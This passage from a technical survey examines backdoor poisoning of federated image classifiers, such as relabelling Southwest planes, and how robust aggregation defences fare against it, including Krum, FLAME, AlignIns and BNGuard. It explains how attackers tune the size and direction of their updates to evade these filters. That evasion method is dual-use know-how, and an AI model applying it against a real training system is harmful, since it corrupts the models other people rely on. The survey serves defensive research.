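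The limit has to be close to the size of honest updates. In Sun and colleagues' experiment on handwritten digits, one of the 30 clients in each round was an attacker, and 90% of honest updates had a norm below 2 in most rounds. A limit of 3 stopped the attack with almost no loss of main-task accuracy, but a limit of 5 did not stop it. After averaging, the attacker could move the shared model by at most 0.1 per round under the first limit and 0.17 under the second, so a small difference determined whether the attack worked. Sun and colleagues give no rule for choosing the limit, $M$.

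Clipping limits the size of updates but doesn't identify malicious ones. A malicious update below the limit counts as much as an honest one, and an attacker who takes part often enough can still move the model a long way through small updates. Backdoors for rare images got past the limit this way in tests by Lycklama and colleagues.

### Distance to the nearest neighbours

Krum compares updates with one another, picks one and discards the rest. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) designed it for groups of computers in which some machines may fail in arbitrary ways, known as Byzantine failures. Their paper, *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proves that a single faulty machine can make the average of the updates take any value, which is why Krum doesn't use an average.

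Two colluding attackers can exploit the obvious rule, which is to pick the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. Suppose the honest updates are 0, 1 and 2, and the attackers send 25 and 97. The five numbers average 25, and the average is the point with the smallest total squared distance to them, so the server picks 25.

Krum avoids this by ignoring distant updates. The operator assumes that at most $f$ of the $n$ updates are malicious, where $n$ must be greater than $2f + 2$. The score of update $i$ is

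$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N_i} \lVert \Delta_i - \Delta_j \rVert^2$$

where $N_i$ contains the $n - f - 2$ updates nearest to it. The lowest score wins.

With five clients, one of them malicious, each score covers the two nearest neighbours. The honest updates lie on a line at 0, 1, 2 and 6. If the attacker sends 1.2, the nearest neighbours are 1 and 2, so its score is $0.2^2 + 0.8^2 = 0.68$. The table gives all the scores for this case and for an attacker who sends 7.

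| Update | Score if the attacker sends 1.2 | Score if the attacker sends 7 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Honest, 0 | 2.44 | 5 |
| Honest, 1 | 1.04 | 2 |
| Honest, 2 | 1.64 | 5 |
| Honest, 6 | 39.04 | 17 |
| Malicious | 0.68 | 26 |

In a one-dimensional example, Krum selects the malicious update when it lies among the honest ones, and the honest update at 1 when the malicious one is far from them. A malicious update of 1.2 looks harmless there. In a model with millions of dimensions, a small change in a direction that doesn't affect how the model classifies ordinary photographs may be enough to make it label Southwest planes as trucks.

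Multi-Krum computes the same scores but averages the $m$ updates that score lowest. Wang and colleagues set $m = n - f$, which in the example means discarding one update. Multi-Krum discards the attacker's update if it is 7, but if it is 1.2, Multi-Krum discards the honest client's update of 6 instead. Both rules need the distances between individual updates, which secure aggregation hides. However, *ByzSecAgg* (2023) proposes a cryptographic scheme that runs Multi-Krum under secure aggregation.

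### The geometric median

The fourth defence, RFA (robust federated aggregation), replaces the average with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. The distances are not squared, so a distant update has no more influence than a near one. In one dimension this is the ordinary median, which is 2 whether the attacker sends 7 or 700. In more dimensions there is no simple formula, so Wang and colleagues used an algorithm that starts from a guess and repeatedly takes a weighted average, giving less weight to updates far from the current guess.

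RFA discards no updates, so the attacker keeps some influence. With only the four honest updates in the example, any point between 1 and 2 is a median. If the attacker sends a large positive number, the median becomes 2, and if they send a large negative number, it becomes 1. This shift does little in one round, but the attacker can repeat it in later rounds.

The next table shows what each rule would return in the example. The honest updates average 2.25.

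| Rule | Result if the attacker sends 1.2 | Result if the attacker sends 7 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain average | 2.04 | 3.2 |
| Clipping at 3, then averaging | 1.44 | 1.8 |
| Krum | 1.2 | 1 |
| Multi-Krum, keeping four | 1.05 | 2.25 |
| Geometric median | 1.2 | 2 |

### Why a malicious update can score best

When updates have many dimensions, an attacker can get a lower (better) Krum score than every honest client without copying any of them. Suppose nine honest updates each lie at distance 1 from their common centre, in unrelated directions. In a space with millions of dimensions, unrelated directions are almost exactly at right angles, so by Pythagoras' theorem the squared distance between two honest updates is about 2. A malicious update at distance 0.5 from the centre, in another unrelated direction, has a squared distance of 1.25 to each honest one. With ten clients and $f = 1$, Krum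 scores each update by adding up its squared distances to the seven nearest others. The malicious update scores 8.75 and each honest one scores 13.25.

The attacker doesn't need to see the other updates to do this. Once a model has nearly converged, honest updates mostly cancel out, so their centre is close to zero and any short update is close to the centre. This is a simplification, partly because honest clients with few images also send short updates, and the attacker has to compete with them.

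Blanchard and colleagues prove that training with Krum converges despite $f$ malicious clients, but their conditions fit federated learning poorly. Honest updates must be independent draws from a single distribution, which rules out non-IID data. They must also be close to their average relative to its length. With ten clients and one attacker, the typical distance from the average must be less than about 21% of that length. Near convergence, the average is short but individual updates still point in different directions, so the condition probably fails at the stage when the attack works best.

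When the conditions hold, the guarantee is roughly that the chosen update points, on average, in a direction that improves the model on its main task. This doesn't exclude backdoors, because such an update can improve accuracy on ordinary pictures and also make the model mislabel Southwest planes.

Multi-Krum had no such guarantee for years. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) proved one for a modified version, and Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, gave the first proof for Multi-Krum itself. Their bounds on its error, meaning the distance between its result and the average of the honest updates, are never worse than those for Krum and are better in realistic conditions. A backdoor that needs only a small change to the weights can still stay within these bounds.

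### The tests of 2020

Wang and colleagues tested the black-box attack and the norm-limited attacks against clipping, Krum, Multi-Krum and RFA, with one attacker every ten rounds. They present the results as curves and give no table of final success rates. They mainly discuss the Southwest planes in CIFAR-10 and a text task. The curves for the Swedish 7s in EMNIST appear in an appendix without specific comment.

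The black-box attack failed against Krum and Multi-Krum because its long updates usually lay too far from the others. Clipping and RFA only slowed the attack, and the backdoor was in the model after enough rounds. Wang and colleagues suggest that part of each malicious update got through.

The white-box attackers passed all four defences, but only after some tuning. On CIFAR-10, the server clipped updates at a norm of 2, and the attacker first trained within a ball of radius 2. This got the backdoor past clipping but not past Krum, Multi-Krum or RFA, so the experimenters shrank the ball. Starting radii of 0.5 and 1.5 worked best, and they reduced the radius by a further 0.2% each round. On EMNIST, they used a radius of 1.5 against clipping and 1 against the other three defences. An attacker who also scaled up the update to replace the shared model had to train in a much smaller ball, with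 a radius of about 0.1 on CIFAR-10 and 0.3 or less on EMNIST.

This tuning is easier in a simulation, where the experimenter can see which defence is running and start again after a failure. A real attacker could get some of the same information by training on clean data to see how large an honest update is, and by checking whether the next model the server sends contains the backdoor.

These filters therefore miss only the edge-case backdoors whose updates are no larger than honest updates and no farther from the rest. The mislabelled planes can get past the filters without resembling anything in the honest clients' data, provided that learning them takes only a small change to the weights.

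Krum can also make the attack stronger. It applies the update it selects at full strength and discards the rest, whereas averaging would dilute a malicious update with others that might correct the mistake. If Krum selects the attacker's update, the attacker replaces the shared model without having to scale the update, so Wang and colleagues didn't test Krum against the version of the attack that uses scaling.

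### Adding a little noise

The fifth defence, weak differential privacy, adds a small random number to every weight of the new model. Full differential privacy needs much more noise. The weak version is used only to defend against attacks, and *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* concludes that it gives clients no reasonable privacy protection.

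In the digit experiment by Sun and colleagues, clipping updates at 5 did not stop the attack by itself, but adding noise helped stop it without much loss of accuracy. A year earlier, Bagdasaryan and colleagues had found that on a word-prediction task, the clipping limits and noise levels that made their backdoor ineffective also greatly reduced the model's accuracy on its main task.

In their introduction, Wang and colleagues list defences based on differential privacy, which add noise, among those that their attack withstands. But in their CIFAR-10 experiment, noise did defend against the backdoor, though it also lowered accuracy both overall and on ordinary planes. Ten honest clients in that experiment apparently held correctly labelled Southwest photographs, which would have weakened the attack even without noise.

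The trade-off makes sense because the noise affects every weight. The CIFAR-10 network has about 9.2 million weights, so noise with a standard deviation of 0.002 per weight has a total norm of about 6, three times the clipping limit. This slightly degrades everything the model has learned. Training by honest clients then restores accuracy on ordinary planes, but nothing restores the backdoor in the rounds between attacks. The model would also get worse at recognising any other images that few clients have, and it did lose more accuracy on correctly labelled Southwest planes than on ordinary ones as the noise increased.

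A NeurIPS reviewer was surprised that defences of this kind did so little against the attack. The reviewer asked whether clipping gave the same guarantees as full differential privacy, and wondered whether the defence was "correctly calibrated", since main-task accuracy had hardly fallen. In the published paper, the graph the reviewer cited shows clipping without noise, so it doesn't show how well adding noise works.

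The doubt about calibration is reasonable. An appendix to the preprint gives a noise level of 0.005 for CIFAR-10, then 0.001 and 0.002 for the same task, so at least one of them is probably mislabelled. All three are far below the level Sun and colleagues used. Their graph gives 0.025 as the standard deviation, but their text calls that figure the variance, which would make the standard deviation about 0.16. The two teams used different networks, so their levels are not directly comparable, but nobody has shown that either team chose the best level.

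### Later tests on the same images

Huang, Li and colleagues (2023) repeated the norm-limited attack with the Southwest planes and the Swedish 7s in *Multi-metrics adaptively identifies backdoors in Federated learning*, and reported exact figures. They trained for 1,500 rounds, three times as long as most of the CIFAR-10 runs in 2020, using ten of 200 clients per round and an attacker in every tenth round. They were proposing a rival defence, so they had some interest in the older ones performing badly.

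Another NeurIPS reviewer had asked why the 2020 tests left out the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean, which take less computation than Krum and RFA and, the reviewer believed, have similar error bounds. The coordinate-wise median takes the median of the clients' values for each weight separately, and the trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values before averaging. Dao and colleagues later tested both against attackers who made up 10% of the clients, poisoned the data and did not limit the norm of their updates. The researchers don't name the rare images they used, so these may not be the 2020 sets.

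The table shows attack success rates in per cent. The figures from Dao and colleagues are averages over the last 30 rounds of the attack.

| Defence | Huang and colleagues, Southwest planes | Huang and colleagues, Swedish 7s | Dao and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Dao and colleagues, handwriting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (plain average) | 55.1 | 96 | 46.6 | 91.6 |
| Clipping | not tested | not tested | 46.8 | 93.8 |
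| Clipping and noise | 53.1 | 89 | not tested | not tested |
| Krum | 59.2 | 12 | 32.5 | 96.5 |
| Multi-Krum | 60.2 | 84 | 35.4 | not reported |
| RFA | 65.3 | 97 | 54.0 | 96.5 |
| Coordinate-wise median | not tested | not tested | 50.7 | 88.5 |
| Trimmed mean | not tested | not tested | 57.3 | 93.0 |

On the Southwest planes, none of the defences that Huang and colleagues took from the 2020 tests helped noticeably against the norm-limited attack. The attack succeeded more often under Krum, Multi-Krum and RFA than with no defence, but the figures are consistent with the same small test set as in 2020, so differences of five or ten points could be due to chance. Clipping with noise lowered main-task accuracy by 13 percentage points and barely reduced the attack's success. Noise worked less well here than in the 2020 experiment, perhaps because no honest client held photographs of the planes.

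Krum did much better on the Swedish 7s, cutting the rate from 96% to 12%, although Wang and colleagues had reported that a tuned attack could get past it. The radius of the ball the attacker used may explain the difference. Huang and colleagues don't report theirs, and a radius small enough to get past clipping could still have been too large to get past Krum.

The best evidence that Krum can strengthen an attack comes from a second experiment, in which honest clients had 10% of the Southwest images with correct labels. The norm-limited attack succeeded 14% of the time with plain averaging, 67% under Krum and 53% under RFA. These differences are too large to be chance. The likely reason is that both rules gave little or no weight to the clients who could have corrected the mistake. When the attacker scaled up the update without limiting its norm, however, Krum lowered the success rate from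 65% to 6%.

Dao and colleagues found that neither Krum nor the coordinate-wise median gave useful protection against the edge-case attack. On CIFAR-10, the attack's success rate peaked at 99.5% under the median, compared with 50.5% under plain averaging. On handwriting data with no attack, the median lowered main-task accuracy from 74.8% to 54.1%, and Krum lowered it to 68.2%.

Their handwriting results also show that an attacker may not need to limit the norm. The edge-case attack used only data poisoning, yet it succeeded 96.5% of the time under Krum, slightly more often than with no defence. Dao and colleagues nevertheless call Krum reliable against repeated attacks, and it did keep a pixel-pattern backdoor's success rate to 0.2%.

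Multi-Krum was no better at picking out the attackers, even though Dao and colleagues told the server exactly how many there were in each round. On CIFAR-10 its malicious acceptance rate, the share of malicious updates it let through, was 16.5%. (They write that this pushed the edge-case attack's success rate below 20%, but their table gives 35.4%.) On handwriting the malicious acceptance rate was 97.9%. Discarding updates at random would have let through only about 90%, so the malicious updates must have looked more typical than the honest ones. This would follow from the geometry if the rare digits were easy to learn and honest writers differed widely.

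Huang and colleagues blame the way these filters measure distance. As the number of dimensions grows, the Euclidean (straight-line) distances to the nearest and farthest points tend to become almost equal. They recommend adding Manhattan distance, which sums the absolute changes in all the weights, because the gap between its largest and smallest values is wider. But Manhattan distances are also larger, and for independent coordinates the gap shrinks relative to the distances as fast as it does with Euclidean distance.

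Their own tests suggest that changing how the filter measures length does little by itself. The norm-limited Southwest attack had a success rate of 54% against a filter that compared only the Euclidean lengths of updates, 65% against one that compared only Manhattan lengths, and 67% against one that used both. The rate fell below 10% only when the filter combined Manhattan length with a measure of the angle between models.

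## Filters that compare the direction of updates or cluster them

Two updates of equal length can change a model in different ways if they point in different directions. Several filters therefore compare directions, and many of these sort the updates into clusters instead of scoring each one separately.

The usual measure is cosine distance. For two lists of numbers $a$ and $b$, it is

$$d(a, b) = 1 - \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

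The distance is 0 if the two lists point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they point in opposite directions. Multiplying either list by ten doesn't change the distance.

### Clustering, clipping and noise

FLAME, which Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues (2021) describe in a paper of the same name, works in three steps:

1. The server computes the cosine distance between every two models it receives and groups them with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that looks for dense clusters. It discards the outliers.
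2. It shrinks long updates to a limit that it recalculates as training goes on.
3. It adds random noise to remove whatever is left of a backdoor.

HDBSCAN determines the number of clusters from the data. If the server always made two clusters, an attacker could plant two different backdoors in the same round, and at least one set of backdoored models would probably be clustered with the honest models.

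FLAME compares whole models rather than updates, which helps it catch scaled attacks. Suppose the current model has a norm of 20, and each honest update has a norm of 1 and is at right angles to the model and to the other updates. The cosine distance between two honest models is then about 0.0025. If an attacker multiplies a similar update by ten, the resulting model is about 0.107 from each honest one, more than 40 times as far. The cosine distance between two updates would be 1 whether or not one of them was scaled. When Xu and colleagues tested scaled updates against FLAME, it rejected all of them.

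Nguyen and colleagues concede that no filter can be sure to find every malicious model, because attackers control both the length and the angle of the updates they send. Their defence uses clustering only to remove the models that would do the most damage, and clipping to limit the rest. These two steps reduce the amount of noise the defence must add, and the paper derives an amount that should be enough. An edge-case attacker who sends a short update at an unremarkable angle would get past both steps, so the defence would depend on the noise.

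### Output layers and signs

DeepSight compares how the models behave. According to *Venomancer* (2024), which tested DeepSight against a different attack, the server feeds random inputs to each model and compares the activations of the output layer. DeepSight then clusters the models and excludes those that seem to contain a well-trained backdoor. The paper's experiments used three sets of 20,000 random inputs.

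If a client trains mostly on pictures labelled "truck", its model will probably favour "truck" even on random noise. But edge-case attackers mix in ordinary pictures partly to avoid this bias, so it may be faint. DeepSight is also slow. Xu and colleagues measured an average of 366 seconds per run, compared with 0.3 seconds for FLAME.

SignGuard uses even less information about each update. It clusters clients by the proportions of weights that went up, went down or stayed the same. Its paper, *Byzantine-robust Federated Learning through Collaborative Malicious Gradient Filtering* (2021), reports that simple sign statistics expose most Byzantine attacks. A backdoor could be harder to spot this way. In a network with 9.2 million weights, reversing the sign of 10,000 changes shifts the proportions by about a tenth of a percentage point at most. Two updates can even point in opposite directions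 and have the same proportions, if one raises the first half of the weights and lowers the second half while the other does the reverse.

AlignIns is meant to fix this by looking at which weights moved. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Direction Alignment Inspection*, Xu, Zhang and Hu (2025) give each update two scores. The first is the cosine similarity between the update and the current model. For the second, the server finds the majority sign of each weight's change across all clients, then calculates the fraction of the update's largest changes that have that sign. If 70 of the 100 largest changes match, the score is 0.7. Checking only the largest changes keeps millions of unimportant weights from dominating the score.

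The server then calculates how far each score $x_i$ is from the median, in standard deviations:

$$\lambda_i = \frac{x_i - \text{median}}{\sigma}$$

It discards an update if either result is too far above or below zero, so it can discard an update for agreeing unusually well with the others. Finally, it clips the remaining updates to their median norm.

The cut-off matters because malicious updates also increase $\sigma$. Suppose 16 honest updates score 0.5 and four malicious ones score 0.3. The standard deviation is 0.08, so the malicious updates are 2.5 standard deviations from the median. They would still be 2.5 away if they scored 0.1, because $\sigma$ would double along with the gap. A cut-off of 3 would therefore never catch them. A lower cut-off catches more malicious updates but discards more honest ones.

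Xu and colleagues report that AlignIns resisted backdoors better than earlier defences on both IID and non-IID data. Their other 2025 paper describes an attack that disguises an update's direction as well as its size, but they did not test AlignIns against it.

### Handwritten digits in a CIFAR-10 model

In that paper, Xu and colleagues simulated 20 clients training a CIFAR-10 classifier, four of them malicious. Each malicious client replaced 30% of its pictures with handwritten digits from MNIST, which are far-OOD images rather than edge cases, and gave all the digits the same CIFAR-10 label.

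The plain version of the attack mostly failed. Multi-Krum, which compares straight-line distances, accepted 5.5% of the malicious updates, and FLAME accepted 4.5%.

In the disguised version, each malicious client first trained a clean model on its own correctly labelled data, then trained the malicious model with penalties for differing from the clean one in size or direction. The attackers didn't need to know what the honest clients had sent or which defence the server was running. The table shows the malicious acceptance rate in per cent with each penalty alone and with both.

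| Version of the attack | Multi-Krum | FLAME |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| Close to the clean model in size | 61.75 | 20.75 |
| Close to the clean model in direction | 29 | 71.75 |
| Close in both | 60.5 | 63.25 |

Each penalty worked best against the filter that measures the same property. An attack that combined both penalties got past each filter more than 60% of the time, so using both filters may not be enough to catch it.

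Under the full disguise, Multi-Krum accepted 60.5% of malicious updates but only 47% of honest ones. FLAME accepted 61% of honest updates, so it did no better than discarding updates at random.

The attack success rate was above 99% with plain averaging and with seven of the eight defences tested, including FLAME, DeepSight and SignGuard. RFA, which uses the geometric median, held it to 67%, but failed completely when nine of the 20 clients were malicious. When the experimenters removed every malicious update, the model still gave the digits the attacker's label 5.9% of the time.

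Four colluding members out of 20, all taking part in every round, is an extreme case even for a consortium of institutions.

Wang and colleagues' projection method, which limits only the norm, did much worse in the same test, getting 5.25% of its updates past Multi-Krum and 8% past FLAME. This may be because clients that have similar data and are still learning send updates that share a common direction, so an update close to zero can be far from their centre. When honest updates cancel out, a short update can instead get an excellent Krum score. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the same method got 80% of its updates past Multi-Krum and 90% past FLAME, slightly more than the new disguise did, so an attacker may not always need to imitate a clean model.

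The attack's success also depended on the type of foreign image. In a model for traffic signs, Multi-Krum and FLAME kept the success rate to 12% and 25% respectively when the attackers used pictures of clothing, but it exceeded 93% when they used photographs of house numbers. Photographs of house numbers and traffic signs both show symbols in colour, so training on one may change a model in much the same way as training on the other. If so, images of Southwest planes should be even easier to hide among images of ordinary planes, but Xu and colleagues did not test edge-case images.

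The paper also proposes a defence, BNGuard, which looks for traces of unusual data in one part of the model.

### Why variety among honest clients hides the attack

Xu and colleagues then simulated 100 clients, with the server picking 20 at random in each round. They tried the disguised attack on both IID and non-IID data. All figures are percentages.

| Filter | Malicious acceptance, IID | Attack success, IID | Malicious acceptance, non-IID | Attack success, non-IID |
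| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Multi-Krum | 1.9 | 8.3 | 44.5 | 99.98 |
| FLAME | 1.2 | 10.3 | 64.8 | 99.99 |

On IID data, both filters did about as well as removing every malicious update, which gave an attack success rate of 10.2%. On non-IID data, both failed completely. Multi-Krum still rejected more than half of the malicious updates, but the rest were enough to plant the backdoor.

To see why variety has this effect, we can model an honest update as the sum of a common part of length 1, which all clients share, and an individual part that reflects the client's own pictures. A malicious update also has a backdoor part of length 1. We assume the individual and backdoor parts are all nearly at right angles to one another, as unrelated directions are in a large model.

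If clients have similar data, the individual parts of their updates are short. With a length of 0.5, the angle between two honest updates is about 37 degrees, while a malicious update is about 53 degrees from each honest one, so a filter can easily distinguish it. If clients have very different data and the individual parts have a length of 3, the two angles are 84.3 and 84.5 degrees. The backdoor part is as long as before, but it adds almost nothing to the angle because honest updates now differ so much from each other.

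A stricter cut-off wouldn't solve this, because it would discard honest updates at nearly the same rate. Measuring the angles more precisely wouldn't help much either, because the individual parts vary in length and the angles between honest updates would still differ by more than 0.2 degrees.

Similar data across clients isn't enough to make these filters reliable. In the experiment with 20 clients, the disguise apparently worked even though the data were IID. Each client there had 2,500 pictures, compared with 500 when there were 100 clients. Xu and colleagues suggest that models trained on fewer pictures overfit to them, which makes the malicious models more distinctive.

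*BackDFL* (Bouchiha, Blanc and Han, 2026) provides further evidence that these filters can work less well when clients' data vary. It studied networks without a server, in which each client filters the models it receives from its neighbours. In one attack on a traffic-sign classifier, which used an optimised pixel pattern, switching from IID to non-IID data raised the highest success rate on any honest client from 5% to 85% with Multi-Krum, from 5% to 36% with FLAME and from 56% to 77% with DeepSight. However, FLAME did slightly better on non-IID data against another attack. The study did not test edge-case images.

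### Tests with edge-case images

Dao and colleagues tested an edge-case attack against FLAME, DeepSight and RFLBAT. RFLBAT compresses the updates to a few dimensions, clusters them and uses cosine similarity to choose which clusters to trust. The attackers were the same as in their tests of Krum and did not try to disguise their updates. The clients' data were non-IID. The table compares the malicious acceptance rates, in per cent, for the edge-case attack and for an attack with a fixed pixel pattern.

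| Filter | CIFAR-10, pixel pattern | CIFAR-10, edge case | Handwriting, pixel pattern | Handwriting, edge case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FLAME | 88.5 | 93.0 | 30.6 | 93.0 |
| DeepSight | 89.6 | 92.3 | 6.3 | 43.3 |
| RFLBAT | 63.8 | 62.9 | 76.5 | 72.5 |

On handwriting, how well FLAME and DeepSight detected backdoors depended heavily on the type of backdoor. FLAME caught 69% of the updates that carried a pixel pattern but only 7% of those that carried an edge-case backdoor. On CIFAR-10, the type hardly mattered because both filters missed nearly all the backdoored updates.

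FLAME did worse than chance at picking out malicious updates. On CIFAR-10, in rounds with an attacker, only 2.6% of the updates it discarded were malicious, compared with about 15% if it had discarded updates at random. It caught 7% of the malicious updates. The figures imply that it discarded roughly four in ten updates overall, so discarding the same number at random would have caught about 40% of the malicious ones. The malicious updates must have been more typical, by FLAME's measure, than many honest ones. The edge-case attack's success rate was 58% with FLAME, 50% with DeepSight and 47% with RFLBAT, compared with 46.6% under plain averaging.

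These results are hard to reconcile with those for the plain attack by Xu and colleagues, which FLAME caught more than 95% of the time. One likely reason is that Dao and colleagues used non-IID data. Another is that rare images resemble the main task's images more closely than handwritten digits resemble CIFAR-10 pictures. The experiments also used different numbers of attackers, so it's unclear from them how much each factor contributed.

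Dao and colleagues also tested two older rules that use the direction of updates but keep every client's update. FoolsGold gives less weight to updates that point the same way, on the assumption that malicious clients resemble each other. That is a poor assumption when there is only one attacker. FoolsGold cut the edge-case success rate on CIFAR-10 to 14.5%, averaged over the last 30 rounds of the attack, but the rate had peaked at 92%. On handwriting, the rate was 95%. The robust learning rate reverses the change to a model weight when too few clients agree on the sign of that change. It cut the success rate to 2.8% on CIFAR-10, after a peak of 100%, and to zero on handwriting. But on handwriting, main-task accuracy fell from 74.8% to 27.9% with this rule and to 10.2% with FoolsGold, even when nobody attacked.

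The most encouraging results for direction-based filters are in *FAROS* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026). Its filter builds on an earlier one called Scope, which exaggerates the largest changes in each update by raising the size of every change to a power before comparing directions. If the power is 2, changes of 0.9 and 0.3 become 0.81 and 0.09, so the larger goes from three times the smaller to nine times. Scope uses a fixed power, while FAROS uses a higher power when the updates agree closely and a lower one when they are spread out. FAROS then finds a core group of similar updates, averages them and keeps the clients closest to that average.

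Hu and colleagues used 200 clients, 20 of them in each round, with non-IID data. Their edge-case attacker used projection to limit the norm of each update. The table gives the results as percentages.

| Defence | CIFAR-10, attack success | CIFAR-10, main-task accuracy | EMNIST, attack success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (plain average) | 63.7 | 88.2 | 88.4 |
| Multi-Krum | 56.7 | 85.9 | 30.0 |
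| Clipping and noise | 15.8 | 72.1 | 85.0 |
| Scope | 5.1 | 85.1 | 16.1 |
| FAROS | 2.7 | 85.9 | 3.8 |

Scope and FAROS both stopped most of the attack with little loss of accuracy, which none of the filters in Dao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test managed. The exact numbers are less certain, because the text of Hu and colleagues' paper contradicts its tables, but both filters appear to work against this attacker either way. For EMNIST, the text gives 5.78% for FAROS and 6.12% for Scope, so the difference between them could be 12 percentage points or almost nothing. The gap between the two filters on CIFAR-10 could easily be chance if Hu and colleagues used the original test set, because one Southwest photograph with its rotations would make up about 2% of it.

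It's less clear that these filters would work against a better-disguised attack, because the attacker limited the size of the updates but didn't match their direction to a clean model. FAROS also amplifies changes less when updates are spread out, so it is least sensitive when honest clients vary a lot, which is when a backdoor is easiest to hide.

None of these experiments combines edge-case images with a disguise for both the size and direction of the update. Xu and colleagues disguised both but planted handwritten digits. Dao and colleagues used edge cases without a disguise, while Hu and colleagues disguised only the size. The combination would probably be harder to detect than any of the three attacks, but how much harder is unknown.

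### Errors and unequal comparisons

Some published results on these filters depend on faulty code. Dao and colleagues found that the software for 3DFed, an attack designed to avoid detection, miscalculated the distances between clusters in its version of DeepSight. The error made DeepSight much worse at finding malicious updates, so the attack looked stronger than it was. The experiments in *Neurotoxin* trained and tested the backdoor on the same data, so their success rates may partly reflect memorised examples.

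Dao and colleagues also found that most attacks with an artificial pattern add it after the software has rescaled the picture's colour values, whereas a real attacker would have to put it on the original picture. One attack became much weaker after they corrected a related mistake. Edge-case attacks avoid this problem because they add no pattern, but their training and test images can still overlap. Dao and colleagues warn that their own software may contain errors and that FLAME's clustering is sensitive to its settings. Poor settings could explain part of FLAME's bad performance in their tests.

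Even with correct code, a comparison of attacks can mislead if one uses more attackers than another. Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *SoK: Splitting the Trigger or Adding Attackers?*, examined attacks that divide a pixel pattern among several clients. Earlier papers had reported that dividing the pattern made a backdoor stronger and harder to detect, but they had compared several attackers, each using a piece of the pattern, with a single attacker using all of it.

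Lian and colleagues ran 875 simulations, including some in which the same number of attackers all used the whole pattern instead of dividing it among themselves. Adding attackers raised the success rate by an average of 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points, depending on the set-up. With the same number of attackers and equal tuning, dividing the pattern changed the success rate by between −16.5 and +18.5 points. The defences tested, including Multi-Krum and FLAME, filtered divided-pattern and whole-pattern updates about equally well.

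They tested only pixel patterns, so their figures don't apply directly to edge cases, but the same problem affects comparisons between edge-case experiments. The attackers supplied about 20% of the updates in Xu and colleagues' main test, 10% in Dao and colleagues' main test and 1% in most of Wang and colleagues' tests. A filter that fails at 20% might be good enough at 1%, where letting through an occasional malicious update does less harm. Papers often don't give enough detail to check this. Of 15 papers that Lian and colleagues examined, four did not report how many clients carried out the attack, and eight did not state whether those clients took part in every round or only when the server happened to pick them.

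## Detectors that look for traces of unusual data in a model

Comparing updates stops working when honest clients differ too much. A server can instead examine each returned model for signs of unusual training data. If a client mixes handwritten digits into photographs of animals and vehicles, the digits may leave a recognisable trace in the model even when the update has an ordinary length and direction.

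### Running averages in the first layer

Many image classifiers contain batch normalisation layers, which keep the numbers inside the network on a steady scale. The network trains on small batches of pictures, and its layers output channels, each of which responds to one feature, such as an edge or a colour. For each channel, a batch normalisation layer calculates the mean and variance over the current batch, subtracts the mean and divides by the square root of the variance. It also keeps running averages of the mean and variance for the finished network to use, because that network may have to classify a single picture rather than a batch.

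In a common set-up, the running mean $\mu^r$ changes after each batch as follows:

$$\mu^r \leftarrow 0.9\,\mu^r + 0.1\,\mu_{batch}$$

After 22 batches, only about 10% of the running mean comes from the value the server sent. The rest comes from the client's own pictures, and the client sends the updated mean back along with the weights.

BNGuard, the defence that Xu and colleagues built against their own disguised attack, uses these averages:

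1. The server adds each update to the current model to recover the client's model, and reads the running means and variances from the first batch normalisation layer. In ResNet-18, the network they used for CIFAR-10, this layer has 64 channels.
2. It reduces the 64 means and 64 variances to four numbers: the mean and variance of the means, and the mean and variance of the variances.
3. It splits the clients into two groups with k-means, an algorithm that places two centres, assigns each client to the nearer one, moves each centre to the middle of its group and repeats.
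4. It averages the updates of the larger group and discards the rest, on the assumption that fewer than half the clients are malicious.

The disguise probably doesn't help here because it works on the weights. Gradient descent doesn't adjust the layer's running averages, which are calculated from everything that passes through the layer, including the digits.

The choice of layer matters a great deal. The percentages in the table are averages over three tests, one with IID data and two with non-IID data.

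| Layers the server reads | Honest updates kept | Malicious updates let through |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | 99.23 | 1.50 |
| Middle | 66.85 | 51.58 |
| Last | 73.46 | 54.92 |
| All | 72.69 | 53.25 |

Xu and colleagues explain that the first layer is closest to the pixels, while later layers transform the image in ways that hide the difference. The mix of classes on each device may also matter. When the server used all the layers, it let through 3.75% of malicious updates on IID CIFAR-10 data but 85% on non-IID data.

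Across three levels of non-IID data, the attack succeeded 7.79% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 0.04% on CIFAR-100 when the server used BNGuard, compared with more than 99% on both when it used FLAME. The 7.79% is close to the lowest achievable rate, because even a model trained without malicious updates gave some digits the attacker's label. BNGuard also remained effective with 100 clients and non-IID data, letting through 3.5% of malicious updates.

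### Near and far data

The foreign images in these tests were pictures of digits, clothing and house numbers. All of them are very different from the main task's data, so we can't tell from these results whether BNGuard would detect edge cases.

A rough calculation, which is only an illustration, suggests that it would have trouble. Pixel values run from 0 for black to 1 for white. CIFAR-10's pictures have a mean of about 0.47, and MNIST's digits, which are white strokes on black, have a mean of about 0.13. If an attacker replaces 30% of a client's pictures with digits, the client's mean becomes

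$$0.7 \times 0.47 + 0.3 \times 0.13 = 0.37$$

Suppose that photographs of Southwest planes have a mean of 0.50. Replacing 30% of the pictures with these gives

$$0.7 \times 0.47 + 0.3 \times 0.50 = 0.48$$

The running means in the first normalisation layer would shift with the pictures' mean pixel values, because the layer before it adds up neighbouring pixels with fixed weights. In a channel whose weights sum to 2, the digits would lower the running mean by 0.20 and the planes would raise it by 0.02. If honest clients' pictures have means between 0.45 and 0.49, the mean for the client with the digits would fall outside that range, while the mean for the client with the planes would fall well within it.

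The layer records more than brightness, though. Photographs of house numbers have a mean of about 0.45, so using them for 30% of the pictures would move a CIFAR-10 client's mean by less than 0.01. BNGuard still let through only 1.25% of the malicious updates in that test, so it must have detected some other difference, perhaps the lower contrast of the house numbers. When the attackers hid house numbers among traffic signs, BNGuard let through 1.5% of malicious updates, compared with 89.5% for Multi-Krum and 94.5% for FLAME.

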